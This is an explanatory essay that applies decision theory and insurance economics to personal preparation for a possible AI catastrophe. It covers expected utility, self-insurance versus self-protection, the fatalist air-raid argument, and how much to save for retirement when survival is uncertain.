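# Personal preparation for an AI catastrophe: what saving, planning and worry are worth when the payoff depends on the outcome

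## The question and the tools for answering it

Personal preparation for an AI catastrophe means whatever an individual does with money, time or attention because advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a disaster, up to and including the death of everyone. Examples include storing food, drawing down a pension, giving to a campaign for stricter safety rules, and worrying. The tools for judging such acts come from the economics of insurance and from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the result depends on things the chooser does not know.

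The value of preparing for an AI catastrophe depends on how likely each outcome is and how much a person loses by preparing for the wrong one. People usually consider only two outcomes, and reason that savings are wasted if AI kills everyone and worry is wasted if it kills nobody. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay in favour of an international ban on more powerful AI systems, makes the first point bluntly, calling all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". For the same reason, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, does not save for retirement. Sceptics make the second point, and fatalists combine the two to conclude that no precaution is worth the trouble. Both points are true but incomplete, because they ignore likelihoods, losses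 and the outcomes in between, where much preparation would be useful.

Published estimates of the danger run from a few per cent or less to near certainty. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will have caused a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10% with a far narrower range, probably because their answers reflect published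 polls. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected estimates from well-known people, including 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The article gives no figure from Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, only his remark that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience that had chosen to hear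 Soares speak. The median estimate, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after.

Some of these figures are for extinction, some for a loss of control that might leave people alive, and some for the death of a tenth of humanity. They also cover different periods, and 10% within a decade is a very different prospect for a thirty-year-old from 10% by 2100. No one has a method for deriving them. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are making "a wild guess", and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit as making up a number to avoid holding a complicated question in one's head. (P(doom) is insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Harford's criticism is fair as far as precision goes. But a person deciding whether to pay into a pension acts on some view of the odds whether or not they write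 it down, and they can use a rough number to check whether their decision changes when the number does. If they would make the same choice at 2% and at 50%, they don't need a better estimate.

### Acts, futures and payoffs

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard framework in 1954. A person has several acts to choose from. The world may turn out in one of several ways, which Savage called states, and each combination of an act and a state produces an outcome that the person values more or less highly. An example in the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* is about an umbrella. The chance of rain is 30%. Carrying the umbrella scores 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, since it is a nuisance; leaving it at home scores −10 in rain and 0 in the dry. Savage's rule is to multiply each score by the probability of the state it belongs to and add up the results, which gives the act's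 expected utility:

- carry it: 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.7
- leave it: 0.30 × (−10) + 0.70 × 0 = −3

So it makes sense to take the umbrella, even though dry weather is more than twice as likely as rain. The umbrella will be a nuisance if it stays dry, but that alone isn't enough to decide whether to take it.

Four states are enough for AI, and this report calls them "futures". Exactly one of them will happen, so their probabilities add up to 100%. The last column of the table gives the payoffs for an invented person, a 40-year-old nurse who does nothing in particular about AI.

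| Future | What happens | Illustrative probability | Nurse's payoff if she changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI causes the death of everyone | 20% | 10 |
| Survivable disaster | AI causes a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a long failure of the power grid, that many people live through | 10% | 30 |
| Transformed future | AI remakes the economy, and people live | 30% | 80 |
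| Ordinary future | Work, money and old age go on much as they do now | 40% | 70 |

The probabilities are illustrative rather than measured, and they are useful mainly because they keep the calculations simple. The 20% for extinction is well above the AI researchers' median and well below Irving's figure, and readers who prefer another number can redo the calculations with it.

The payoffs are invented too. Each is the value to the nurse of her whole life from today onward, on a scale where 0 is dying tonight and 100 is about as good as a life gets. Extinction scores 10 rather than 0 because she would have some years before it, which she could spend well or badly. The puzzle about wasted savings depends on those years, since savings are wasted in the extinction future only if the saver could have enjoyed the money before the end.

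Payoffs also differ from sums of money. *Decision Theory* describes someone stranded on a cold night who needs exactly $1 for the bus. A stranger offers either $1 outright or a coin toss for $2.02. The toss is worth $1.01 on average, but the sure dollar is the sensible choice because it covers the fare, and a second dollar would add almost nothing. If $1 is worth 100 units to the traveller and $2.02 is worth 102, the toss has an expected utility of 51, compared with 100 for the sure dollar. The value of one more unit of money, which economists call the marginal utility of money, generally falls as a person gets richer. It can also differ from one future to the next, since a thousand dollars might matter a great deal to someone out of work and hardly at all to someone living amid plenty.

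With the table's figures, the nurse's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 70, or 57. This is a weighted average, and she doesn't get 57 in any of the four futures. She can compare it with the same sum for something else she might do.

### Two ways to act on a risk

Preparation can reduce the size of a loss or its probability. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called the first self-insurance and the second self-protection. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* (Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt, 2010) explains the difference with a homeowner who fears burglars. Buying a safe is self-insurance, because she would lose less in a burglary, while fitting an alarm is self-protection, because it makes a burglary less likely. Some purchases do both. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) gives the example of good car brakes, which prevent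 some accidents and make others less severe.

In symbols, let *w* be the homeowner's wealth, *L* the loss, *p* its probability, *c* what she spends on the precaution, and *u* the utility she gets from the wealth she ends up with. Her expected utility is then

- with self-insurance: *p* × *u*(*w* − *c* − *L*(*c*)) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − *c*)
- with self-protection: *p*(*c*) × *u*(*w* − *c* − *L*) + (1 − *p*(*c*)) × *u*(*w* − *c*)

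The two lines differ only in what the spending reduces, which is *L* in the first and *p* in the second. In both, she pays *c* whether or not the burglar comes.

Self-protection, such as a burglar alarm, makes a bad outcome less likely but slightly worse if it still happens. Suppose a homeowner has $100,000 and faces a 10% chance of a burglary that would cost her $50,000. A $2,000 safe would cut the loss to $20,000, while a $2,000 alarm would cut the chance to 4%. Either would leave her with $96,000 on average, compared with $95,000 if she bought neither. But if the burglary happened anyway, she would have $78,000 with the safe and $48,000 with the alarm, which is $2,000 less than if she had bought nothing.

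This is the intuition behind a result that Courbage and colleagues trace to Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt in 1985. The more a person dislikes risk, the more they will spend on self-insurance, but their spending on self-protection may rise or fall. Even for self-insurance, the rule can fail when the precaution may not work, because the cautious person then also risks paying for useless equipment and still suffering the full loss. This exception is a serious concern for AI because nobody has tested a household precaution against an AI catastrophe.

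Ehrlich and Becker defined self-insurance as reducing the size of a loss. Here the term also covers saving and any other effort that changes how a person fares in a given future without changing the chance of that future. This is a modest extension, because Lohse and colleagues describe self-insurance as a transfer of wealth from the good state of the world to the bad one, and saving is also a transfer. It moves wealth from the present, which is common to every future, to the futures in which the saver is still alive. Self-protection here likewise covers any effort that changes the chance of a future.

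### Splitting the gain from an act

Savage's formula uses a single set of probabilities, which stays the same whatever the person does. That suits the umbrella, since carrying one doesn't affect the weather, but it can't represent self-protection, where the act changes the probabilities. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey solved this by using, for each act, the probabilities that hold given that act. In Jeffrey's example, a dinner guest is choosing which wine to bring. The host will serve chicken or beef, and the guest is 75% sure that the host will pick the meat to suit the wine. White wine scores 1 with chicken and −1 with beef; red scores 0 with chicken and 1 with beef. The expected score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 for white and 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for red, so the guest should bring red.

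Jeffrey's version needs one restriction, because an act can be a sign of something without causing it. People who save a lot may tend to expect the world to last, but opening a savings account does nothing to make it last. Philosophers developed causal decision theory in response to such cases. It counts only an act's effects, and the changes in probability below are likewise only those that an act causes.

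Now compare any new act with what the person would otherwise do. Number the futures 1 to 4. Let *p* stand for the old probabilities and *u* for the old payoffs, *q* for the new probabilities and *v* for the new payoffs. The gain from switching is the new expected utility minus the old:

gain = (*q*₁*v*₁ + … + *q*₄*v*₄) − (*p*₁*u*₁ + … + *p*₄*u*₄)

Add *p*₁*v*₁ + … + *p*₄*v*₄, the new payoffs at the old probabilities, and subtract it again. Nothing has changed, but the terms now fall into two groups:

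gain = [*p*₁(*v*₁ − *u*₁) + … + *p*₄(*v*₄ − *u*₄)] + [(*q*₁ − *p*₁)*v*₁ + … + (*q*₄ − *p*₄)*v*₄]

The first bracket is the change in payoff within each future, weighted by the old probabilities. The whole effect of self-insurance is in this bracket. The second bracket is the change in each probability, weighted by the new payoffs. It contains the benefit of self-protection, but the cost of self-protection is in the first bracket, along with every other cost.

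Suppose the nurse is considering joining a neighbourhood committee that stores water and medicines and also lobbies for stricter AI laws. Dues and lost evenings lower her payoff by 1 point in every future, while the stores add 12 points in a survivable disaster. Suppose also that her lobbying moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the ordinary future, an absurdly large effect for one person. Her payoffs, in the order of the table, go from 10, 30, 80 and 70 to 9, 41, 79 and 69. The probabilities go from 20%, 10%, 30% and 40% to 19%, 10%, 30% and 41%.

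- First sum: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × 11 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- Second sum: (−0.01) × 9 + 0.01 × 69 = 0.6

The gain is 0.8. Working out the new expected utility directly gives 57.8 against the old 57, so the two routes agree. (One could equally weight the first sum by the new probabilities and the second by the old payoffs. The total never changes, though in other examples the two parts would come out slightly different.)

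Splitting the calculation lets us doubt each part separately. If we replace the absurd percentage point with one part in a billion, the second sum nearly vanishes, but the committee is still worth 0.2 to her, entirely because of the water and the medicines. If we keep the percentage point but take away the stores, the first sum drops to −1 and the second is still 0.6, so for her own sake she should stay at home. The calculation gives this result even though taking part would make human extinction a full percentage point less likely, because the payoffs measure only how well her own life goes.

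The second sum becomes much larger when it counts other people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) discusses a plan to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. He observes that if they cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is the second sum with lives as the payoff, since it multiplies a thousandth by a world population of more than eight billion. The multiplication is correct, so only the thousandth is in doubt. Gowers supposes that figure for a whole profession, not for one person.

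### Futures that drop out of the comparison

A person choosing between two acts can often ignore some of the futures. By Savage's sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some state, the preference between them should not depend on what that outcome is. This follows from the first sum, because *v* − *u* is zero where the payoffs are equal, and the term disappears whatever its probability. As long as neither act changes the probabilities, the choice depends only on the futures in which the payoffs differ.

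Suppose the nurse has already set aside $5,000 and is deciding whether to keep it in the bank or in banknotes at home. In extinction the choice makes no difference, because she dies with the money unspent either way. In a survivable disaster, with the payment systems down, banknotes are worth 4 points more to her. In the transformed and ordinary futures they are worth 1 point less, because of lost interest and the risk of theft. The expected gain from banknotes is 0.1 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.3, so the bank is better. If she raises the probability of extinction from 20% to 60% and halves the other three, the gain is −0.15 and the bank is still better. The same would be true at 99% if the other three kept the same proportions. She can therefore make this decision without settling the dispute about P(doom), by judging how likely a survivable disaster is compared with the two better futures.

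The economist Maurice Allais challenged Savage's principle in 1953 with a lottery of a hundred tickets. In the first choice, one gamble pays $1 million whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the remaining 89. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is identical except that those 89 tickets now pay nothing under either gamble, and many of the same people switch to the chance of $5 million. Switching is irrational under Savage's theory, because in each choice the 89 tickets pay the same under both gambles, and no way of assigning utilities to the dollars makes the two choices consistent. Allais thought the pattern was reasonable, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has since developed a theory that permits it.

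The same disagreement arises in the AI case, where extinction plays the role of the 89 tickets. Someone who strongly values a guarantee might choose safe investments if extinction were impossible and risky ones if it were likely, reasoning that nothing is guaranteed in the second case, even though both portfolios are equally useless in extinction. That person can't entirely ignore the extinction future when choosing investments, but someone who accepts expected utility can.

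A future can be crossed off only when both acts turn out equally well in it, so anything a person gives up in every future keeps every future in the comparison. If we ignore the committee's lobbying, its stores are useful in only one of the four futures, but the nurse gives up her evenings in all four. Her expected gain from joining is 0.1 × 12 − 1, or 0.2. With extinction at 60% and the other probabilities halved, it is 0.05 × 12 − 1, or −0.4, and she should not join. The stores are useless if humanity goes extinct, but a higher chance of extinction still changes the answer because it lowers the chance of the future in which they are useful. In general, a precaution that requires giving something up in every future is worth taking when its benefit, multiplied by the chance of the futures in which that benefit arrives, exceeds what is given up. The choice between the bank and the banknotes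 did not need this test because the nurse had already put the money aside. The decision whether to put it aside at all does need it, since she would forgo the spending in every future, including the one in which nobody lives to draw the money out.

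## The air-raid shelter: are precautions pointless if the outcome will be what it will be?

Fatalists argue that such calculations are unnecessary. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls that their argument was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. When the siren sounds and someone sets off for the air-raid shelter, the fatalist objects that a bomb either is going to kill them tonight or isn't. If it is, any precautions will be ineffective, and if it isn't, they will be superfluous, so there is no point in going. Some people extended the idea to single bombs, saying that a bomb with your number on it would kill you whether or not you took shelter, and that any other bomb was no danger to you.

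Applied to AI, the argument is that either AI will kill everyone or it won't, so preparing is either useless or unnecessary. The argument applies equally to seat belts and vaccines, which is a good reason to distrust it. Dummett assumes that nobody wants to accept the conclusion. The hard part is finding the step that fails, which matters because the fatalist's advice is correct in some situations.

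### The Idle Argument

The argument that precautions are pointless appears in Cicero's *De Fato*, written in 44 BC, in a version about illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other must be fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without fate, since it only requires that the statement "you will recover" has always been true or has always been false.

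One reply to the fatalist is to deny that such statements are true or false in advance. Epicurus gave this reply, and so did Aristotle on the most common interpretation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*. Dummett thinks it gains little, because the fatalist can start again from the claim that "you will die in this raid" will either become true or become false, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

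Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed that fate settles everything but still rejected the Idle Argument. In Cicero's account, he held that many events are fated only in combination with others. Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. A patient's recovery and the call to the doctor may likewise be fated together, with the recovery happening because of the call. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, translates further examples, though he thinks Chrysippus used them against a related objection about praise and blame. In one, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without a scratch. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down as a result, because the person who made the prediction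 was counting on his excellent guard.

An outcome can be certain and still depend on what someone does. Even if it is already settled that a patient will recover, it can still be true that they would die without treatment.

Chrysippus did allow that some events happen whatever anyone does. The example in Cicero, that Socrates will die on a particular day, has puzzled scholars. Ferreira reports an objection by the historian of philosophy Susanne Bobzien to one reading of the passage. If some deaths are fixed in this way and nobody can tell which, a sick person can say that theirs may be one of them and not call a doctor. This is a fair worry about the text, but a patient can still make the decision without knowing whether their illness is the kind a doctor can cure, as long as they have a rough idea of how likely that is and what the doctor charges.

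### Where the bomb falls

Take a London clerk who hears the siren at supper. The probabilities below are invented.

| Where the bomb falls | Probability | If he stays at home | If he goes to the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere near | 95% | lives | lives |
| Near miss | 4% | dies | lives |
| Direct hit | 1% | dies | dies |

His risk of death is 5% at home and 1% in the shelter. Survival scores 100 and death scores 0, and a cold night on a bench takes off 1 point whether or not he survives. Staying at home has an expected utility of 95. Going to the shelter has an expected utility of 0.95 × 99 + 0.04 × 99 + 0.01 × (−1) = 98. He should go, even though on 96 nights out of 100 the trip makes no difference to whether he lives.

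Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, sets up the raid in much the same way, with a large bomb that kills people even if they take shelter, a small bomb that kills only those who stay put, and no bomb. He treats the three as equally likely, scores life at 100 and death at −100, and subtracts 1 for the effort of taking cover. The expected value is about 32 for sheltering and about −33 for staying put.

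The fatalist divides the night differently, by whether the clerk dies:

| | He dies tonight | He lives |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 100 |
| Goes to the shelter | −1 | 99 |

Every number in the table is correct, and staying at home scores one point higher in both columns, but the table leaves out that going to the shelter lowers the risk of death from 5% to 1%. With those probabilities included, staying scores 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 100 = 95 and going scores 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 99 = 98, as before. The fatalist's advice would be sound only if the risk of death were the same in both rows. If it were 5% in each, staying would score 95 and going 94.

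Counting nights also makes it easier to judge the fatalist's two claims. In 100 raids that match the percentages exactly, the clerk survives 99 if he always takes shelter. The shelter is indeed superfluous on 95 of those nights, but it saves his life on the other 4. If he always stays at home, 5 of the nights are fatal, and the shelter would have saved him on 4 of them. It fails to protect him only on the night of the direct hit.

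### Why the argument seems to work

Dummett tries to refute the fatalist without using probabilities, by examining the word "if". The fatalist moves from "you will live" to "if you take no precautions, you will live", and from there to "your precautions will not be what saves you". Dummett grants a sense of "if" so weak that the first step works, because "if you take no precautions, you will live" is true simply because you will live. But in that sense "if you take no precautions, you will die" is also true, as long as you take precautions. A precaution is effective when you will live if you take it and die if you don't. The fatalist's "if" sentence is compatible with both of those conditions, so it can't show that the precaution is ineffective. A stronger "if" would prevent "you will live" and "you will die" from both being true if you take no precautions. But in that sense, "you will live"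 no longer implies that you would live without precautions, since going to the shelter may be what saves you.

Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, finds this roughly right but thinks it leaves something out, because it doesn't explain why anyone should find the argument convincing. People who hear it don't seem to be confusing two meanings of "if". In slightly simplified form, Stalnaker's reconstruction runs:

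1. Either I will die in this raid or I won't.
2. Suppose I will.
3. Then I will die even if I take precautions.
4. So precautions are ineffective.
5. Suppose instead that I won't.
6. Then I will live even if I take no precautions.
7. So precautions are unnecessary.
8. Therefore precautions are either ineffective or unnecessary.

Stalnaker accepts lines 2 to 4 as everyday reasoning. Someone who somehow knew they were going to die, and hadn't yet decided about the shelter, would be right to conclude that the shelter was pointless. Lines 5 to 7 are reasonable in the same way. But an inference can be reasonable without being valid. In a valid inference, a true premise guarantees a true conclusion. Here it doesn't, since the premise that I will die tonight may be true only because I am going to stay at home. The conclusion is reasonable because the person already accepts the premise when deciding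 what to do.

The argument goes wrong at line 8, which has this pattern: A or B; C follows from A; D follows from B; therefore C or D. The pattern is safe if C and D follow validly, but not if C follows only for someone who has come to accept A, and D only for someone who has come to accept B. It fails here because someone running for the shelter has accepted neither A nor B.

Bledin's puzzle about cats illustrates the same mistake in a case where nothing is at stake. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and a grey one, and Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and an orange one. One of the six cats is missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. If Rose lost a cat, it is twice as likely to be orange as grey, and if Pearl lost a cat, it is twice as likely to be grey as orange. One of the two women did lose a cat, yet it would be wrong to conclude that orange and grey are not equally likely,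 because there are three cats of each colour. What is likely depends on what a person knows, and so does what they should do. Bledin concludes that the fatalist has shown only that you are better off staying put when you know how the raid will end.

### Act-state independence

Smoking is a harder case. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, describes deciding to quit in 2013 to avoid cancer. He enjoyed smoking, so he would rather smoke and stay healthy than stay healthy without smoking. If he was going to get cancer anyway, he would still rather have smoked. It seems to follow that he should have kept smoking. Charlow argues that Stalnaker's diagnosis doesn't help much here. The fatalist needed questionable reasoning to derive "if I die, precautions are pointless", but "if I get cancer, it's better to smoke" follows directly from Charlow's preferences. That claim looks plainly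 true, and so does the matching claim about staying healthy.

The rule that seems to favour smoking is dominance, under which a person should choose an act that is better than the alternatives in every state. Dominance is attractive because it can be applied without probabilities, but it is reliable only under act-state independence, the condition that the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the states. In Charlow's notation, Pr(*s* | *a*) = Pr(*s*) for every state *s* and every act *a*. The condition fails for cancer because smoking makes it more likely, and for death in the raid because staying at home makes that more likely. Charlow calls such a way of setting out a decision malformed. Without the condition, dominance would count against any sacrifice whose whole purpose is to make something bad less likely. His examples include military spending, paying protection money and giving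 up cigarettes, and the same would apply to everything insurance economists call self-protection.

According to Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, anyone who wants to use dominance must first divide up the states so that the choice has no influence on which one obtains, and then check whether one act is still better in all of them. For someone unsure of the medical facts, they suggest redrawing the columns as "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer". Lighting a cigarette doesn't change which of these is true. If smoking is harmless, the smoker gains the pleasure of it, but if it causes cancer, the smoker risks losing far more. Smoking is no longer better in both columns, so the decision depends on how likely it is that smoking causes cancer.

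The table of bomb sites does the same for the air raid. The clerk can't affect where the bomb lands, so dominance reasoning would be legitimate, but neither act dominates. Staying is better by 1 point if the bomb falls far away or scores a direct hit, and going is better by 99 points if it is a near miss. Whether an act counts as self-insurance or self-protection can also depend on how a person divides the futures. Going to the shelter is self-insurance if the futures are places where the bomb may fall, because it changes only how the clerk fares in each, but it is self-protection if the futures are "he dies" and "he lives", because it changes their probabilities. The gain from going is 3 points on either description.

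In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if they did it. As Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out their formula, the value of an act *A* is

U(*A*) = Σ prob(if *A* were done, *S* would result) × D(*S*)

where D(*S*) is how desirable the outcome *S* is, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. There is a 5% chance that the clerk would die if he stayed and a 1% chance that he would die if he went, so the formula gives 95 and 98 once more. The fatalist has answered a different question, namely which act is better given that the clerk dies, and which is better given that he lives.

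Cantwell (2006), in *The Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, distinguishes two readings of the premises. On the first, "if" introduces something a person might learn or take for granted. "If I die tonight, I'll be better off having stayed at home" is then true, since the clerk will at least have finished his supper. But premises read this way lead to the fatalist's conclusion only if we also assume independence, which is false in this case. On the second reading, the premises concern what would happen under each choice. They then need no extra assumption, but they may not be true, and independence is an important part of any argument that they are. Suppose the clerk is going to stay at home and die in a near miss. The premise that he would do no better in the shelter is then false, because he would survive there.

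### Direct hits and near misses from AI

"AI will kill everyone or it won't" has the same defect as "he dies or he lives". Both list the possible outcomes but leave out what an action could have changed along the way.

Extinction is the equivalent of a direct hit, and the fatalist is right that the nurse's supplies of water and medicine would be useless in that future. But the fatalist is wrong to call precautions superfluous if AI doesn't kill everyone, because the remaining 80% includes the 10% chance of a survivable disaster, the equivalent of a near miss. Within that 80%, she has a one in eight chance of gaining 12 points from the supplies, which on average leaves her half a point better off after subtracting the 1 point she gives up to buy them.

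Storing water doesn't change the chance of any of the four futures, so act-state independence holds. She could therefore use dominance if one choice were better in all four, but neither is, because the supplies leave her worse off in three and better off in one.

The fatalist could still be right about household precautions if AI disasters leave little room for near misses, and how much room they leave is an open question. In the air raid, if going to the shelter loses the clerk 1 point, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a near miss is above 1%. If every bomb were big enough to flatten the shelter too, he should stay and finish his supper. Some people think of AI in roughly this way, expecting that a system capable of killing a large part of humanity would go on to kill the rest. If we take Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% as the chance of extinction, supplies worth 12 points in every other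 future would add about a thousandth of a point to the nurse's expected utility. A person with that view has a good reason not to stock up for an AI disaster. But that reason is a belief about what AI disasters would be like, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that the future will be whatever it will be.

Some acts are meant to make extinction less likely, and for those the extinction column has to be split in two. Suppose that, of the nurse's 20%, there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone whatever anybody does, and a 15% chance that it does so only if governments fail to impose rules that would have prevented it. These figures are invented, like the bombing odds. Effective rules would then cut the risk from 20% to 5%, much as the shelter cut the clerk's from 5% to 1%. Chrysippus would have recognised the 15% as a disaster fated together with the failure to prevent it. The same event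 can therefore be like a direct hit for a household, which has no defence against it, but like a near miss for governments, which might have one. One person's influence on what governments do is tiny, but its size has to be estimated, whereas the fatalist claimed to show, without measuring anything, that it was zero.

It is also a mistake to argue that everyone should prepare because some preparation would help in any survivable disaster. Charlow discusses a well-known puzzle that shows why. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither saves nine. Whichever shaft they are in, it is best to block a shaft, and their location doesn't depend on what the rescuer does, so independence holds. Yet a rescuer who has no idea where they are should leave both shafts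 open, because a guess would save only five on average. The rescuer has to choose a particular shaft to block, and neither choice is best in both cases. Preparing for disaster is much the same. Food, banknotes and a cottage far from the city are separate purchases that help in different disasters, so each has to be worth its own cost.

Extinction differs from a direct hit in its timing. The bomb kills the clerk within the hour, so all he can lose by taking a useless precaution is a warm evening. Extinction from AI might be ten or thirty years away, and until then the nurse can spend her money or lock it away.

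## The retirement account: how much to save when you may not live to spend it

Nate Soares opened a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension account, while working as an engineer at Google. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that he hadn't paid into it for a decade. The host asked whether he thought it more likely than not that humans would be gone in ten years. He replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Soares doesn't regard human extinction as inevitable, and his job is to try to prevent it. He also still has the account, which is less drastic than cashing in a pension and spending it.

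Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, shares much of this pessimism but keeps saving. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he thinks it very likely that an artificial general intelligence built reasonably soon would wipe out everything of value, but he still advises readers to save for retirement to most, though not all, of the extent they otherwise would. An ordinary future may still arrive, and money could be very useful in some of the stranger ones. In his view, living as if there were no tomorrow is enjoyable for a day or perhaps a month, and then people start to dread the future they have neglected. If he is right, saving for a pension has some benefit even if AI causes extinction, because it spares the saver some of that dread in the years before.

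Daniel Ellsberg and Alain Enthoven, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, the think tank that planned American nuclear strategy, stayed out of its generous retirement plan because neither expected to collect on it. They were in their late twenties and the youngest members of their department. Ellsberg, who lived to be 92, tells the story in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, and Nielsen (2026) quotes the passage in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* tells the same story about Ellsberg, but takes it from the same book. This evidence doesn't support the broader version that Mowshowitz mentions and that often comes up in discussions of saving and AI risk, in which RAND's staff in general didn't pay into their pensions because they expected a nuclear war.

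### The argument on the forums

People who take AI risk seriously have argued about pensions for years on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong post, makes the case against saving. It predicts superintelligence within 20 years and argues that money put aside for longer than that will return almost nothing. The savings would be wasted if superintelligence goes badly, and they would hardly matter if it goes well, because a dollar would then buy so much that almost anyone could live like the rich.

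One commenter objects that superintelligence may not arrive on time, and that reaching retirement age with no savings is miserable, especially for someone used to spending a whole income. The commenter concludes that short timelines justify a smaller pension but probably not going without one. Another argues that an uncertain future is when people most want options, such as being able to take time off and think after losing a job to automation. A third lists earlier predictions of the end, from the Second Coming to grey goo, and says the record favours betting against such predictions. That record is good evidence that people become overconfident about doom, but weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.

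The most extreme position appears in *Enter the WorldsEnd* (Choudhary, 2024), which describes people who accept that the end is near, don't save for retirement, and try not to repay their debts to institutions. LessWrong readers voted the post down to a score of −25. On 18 November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked on the same site, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, whether shorter timelines had led anyone to stop. The first two people to answer both thought stopping was a bad idea. One had become more careful with money to get through the strange times they expected. In another thread, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone who compared the situation to a terminal diagnosis was still saving for retirement, but also spending more freely and throwing more parties.

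Some people in these exchanges say to plan for the futures in which you survive, and others say to scale your saving by the chance of an ordinary retirement. For a person who puts that chance at one half, the second rule gives half as much saving as the first. Economists have a model that can test both rules.

### Saving under an uncertain lifetime

The model goes back to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Menahem Yaari was still a doctoral student when he became the first economist to bring annuities into the standard theory of how people save over a lifetime, according to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*. His version treats time as continuous. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, give a simpler one that divides life into periods. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be what a person spends in each period, *u* the utility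 of that spending, and *q* the probability of living into the period. Expected lifetime utility is then

*U* = *q*₁*u*(*c*₁) + *q*₂*u*(*c*₂) + … + *q*ₜ*u*(*c*ₜ)

where *t* is the last period anyone could reach. Multiplying by *q* has the same effect as impatience. Someone certain to be alive next year who cares about it only 80% as much as this year would have the same formula as a perfectly patient person with an 80% chance of living that long. It makes no difference to the formula whether the threat is a heart attack or a hostile AI. Paying into a pension doesn't change the odds of either, so it is self-insurance.

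Two periods are enough to get an answer. Suppose a worker earns 100 during her career and nothing afterwards, and savings earn no interest. She will live to retire with survival probability *s*. If she saves *x*, she spends 100 − *x* now and, if she lives, *x* in retirement. Suppose also that her utility is the logarithm of her spending, which means that every doubling of her spending is worth the same to her. Her expected utility is

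ln(100 − *x*) + *s* × ln(*x*)

One more unit of saving loses her 1/(100 − *x*) today and gains her *s*/*x* on average later. While the gain is larger she should save more, and while the loss is larger she should save less, so the best amount makes them equal. That gives *x* = *s*(100 − *x*), or

*x* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*)

If she is certain to live, she saves 50 and spends 50 in each period. At a survival probability of 0.8 she saves 44, at 0.5 she saves 33, and at 0.2 she saves 17. Her saving falls more slowly than her chance of survival because the less she saves, the more each unit would be worth to her in old age. Interest would not change these amounts. With logarithmic utility, a better return makes saving more attractive but also lets her fund the same retirement with less saving, and the two effects cancel.

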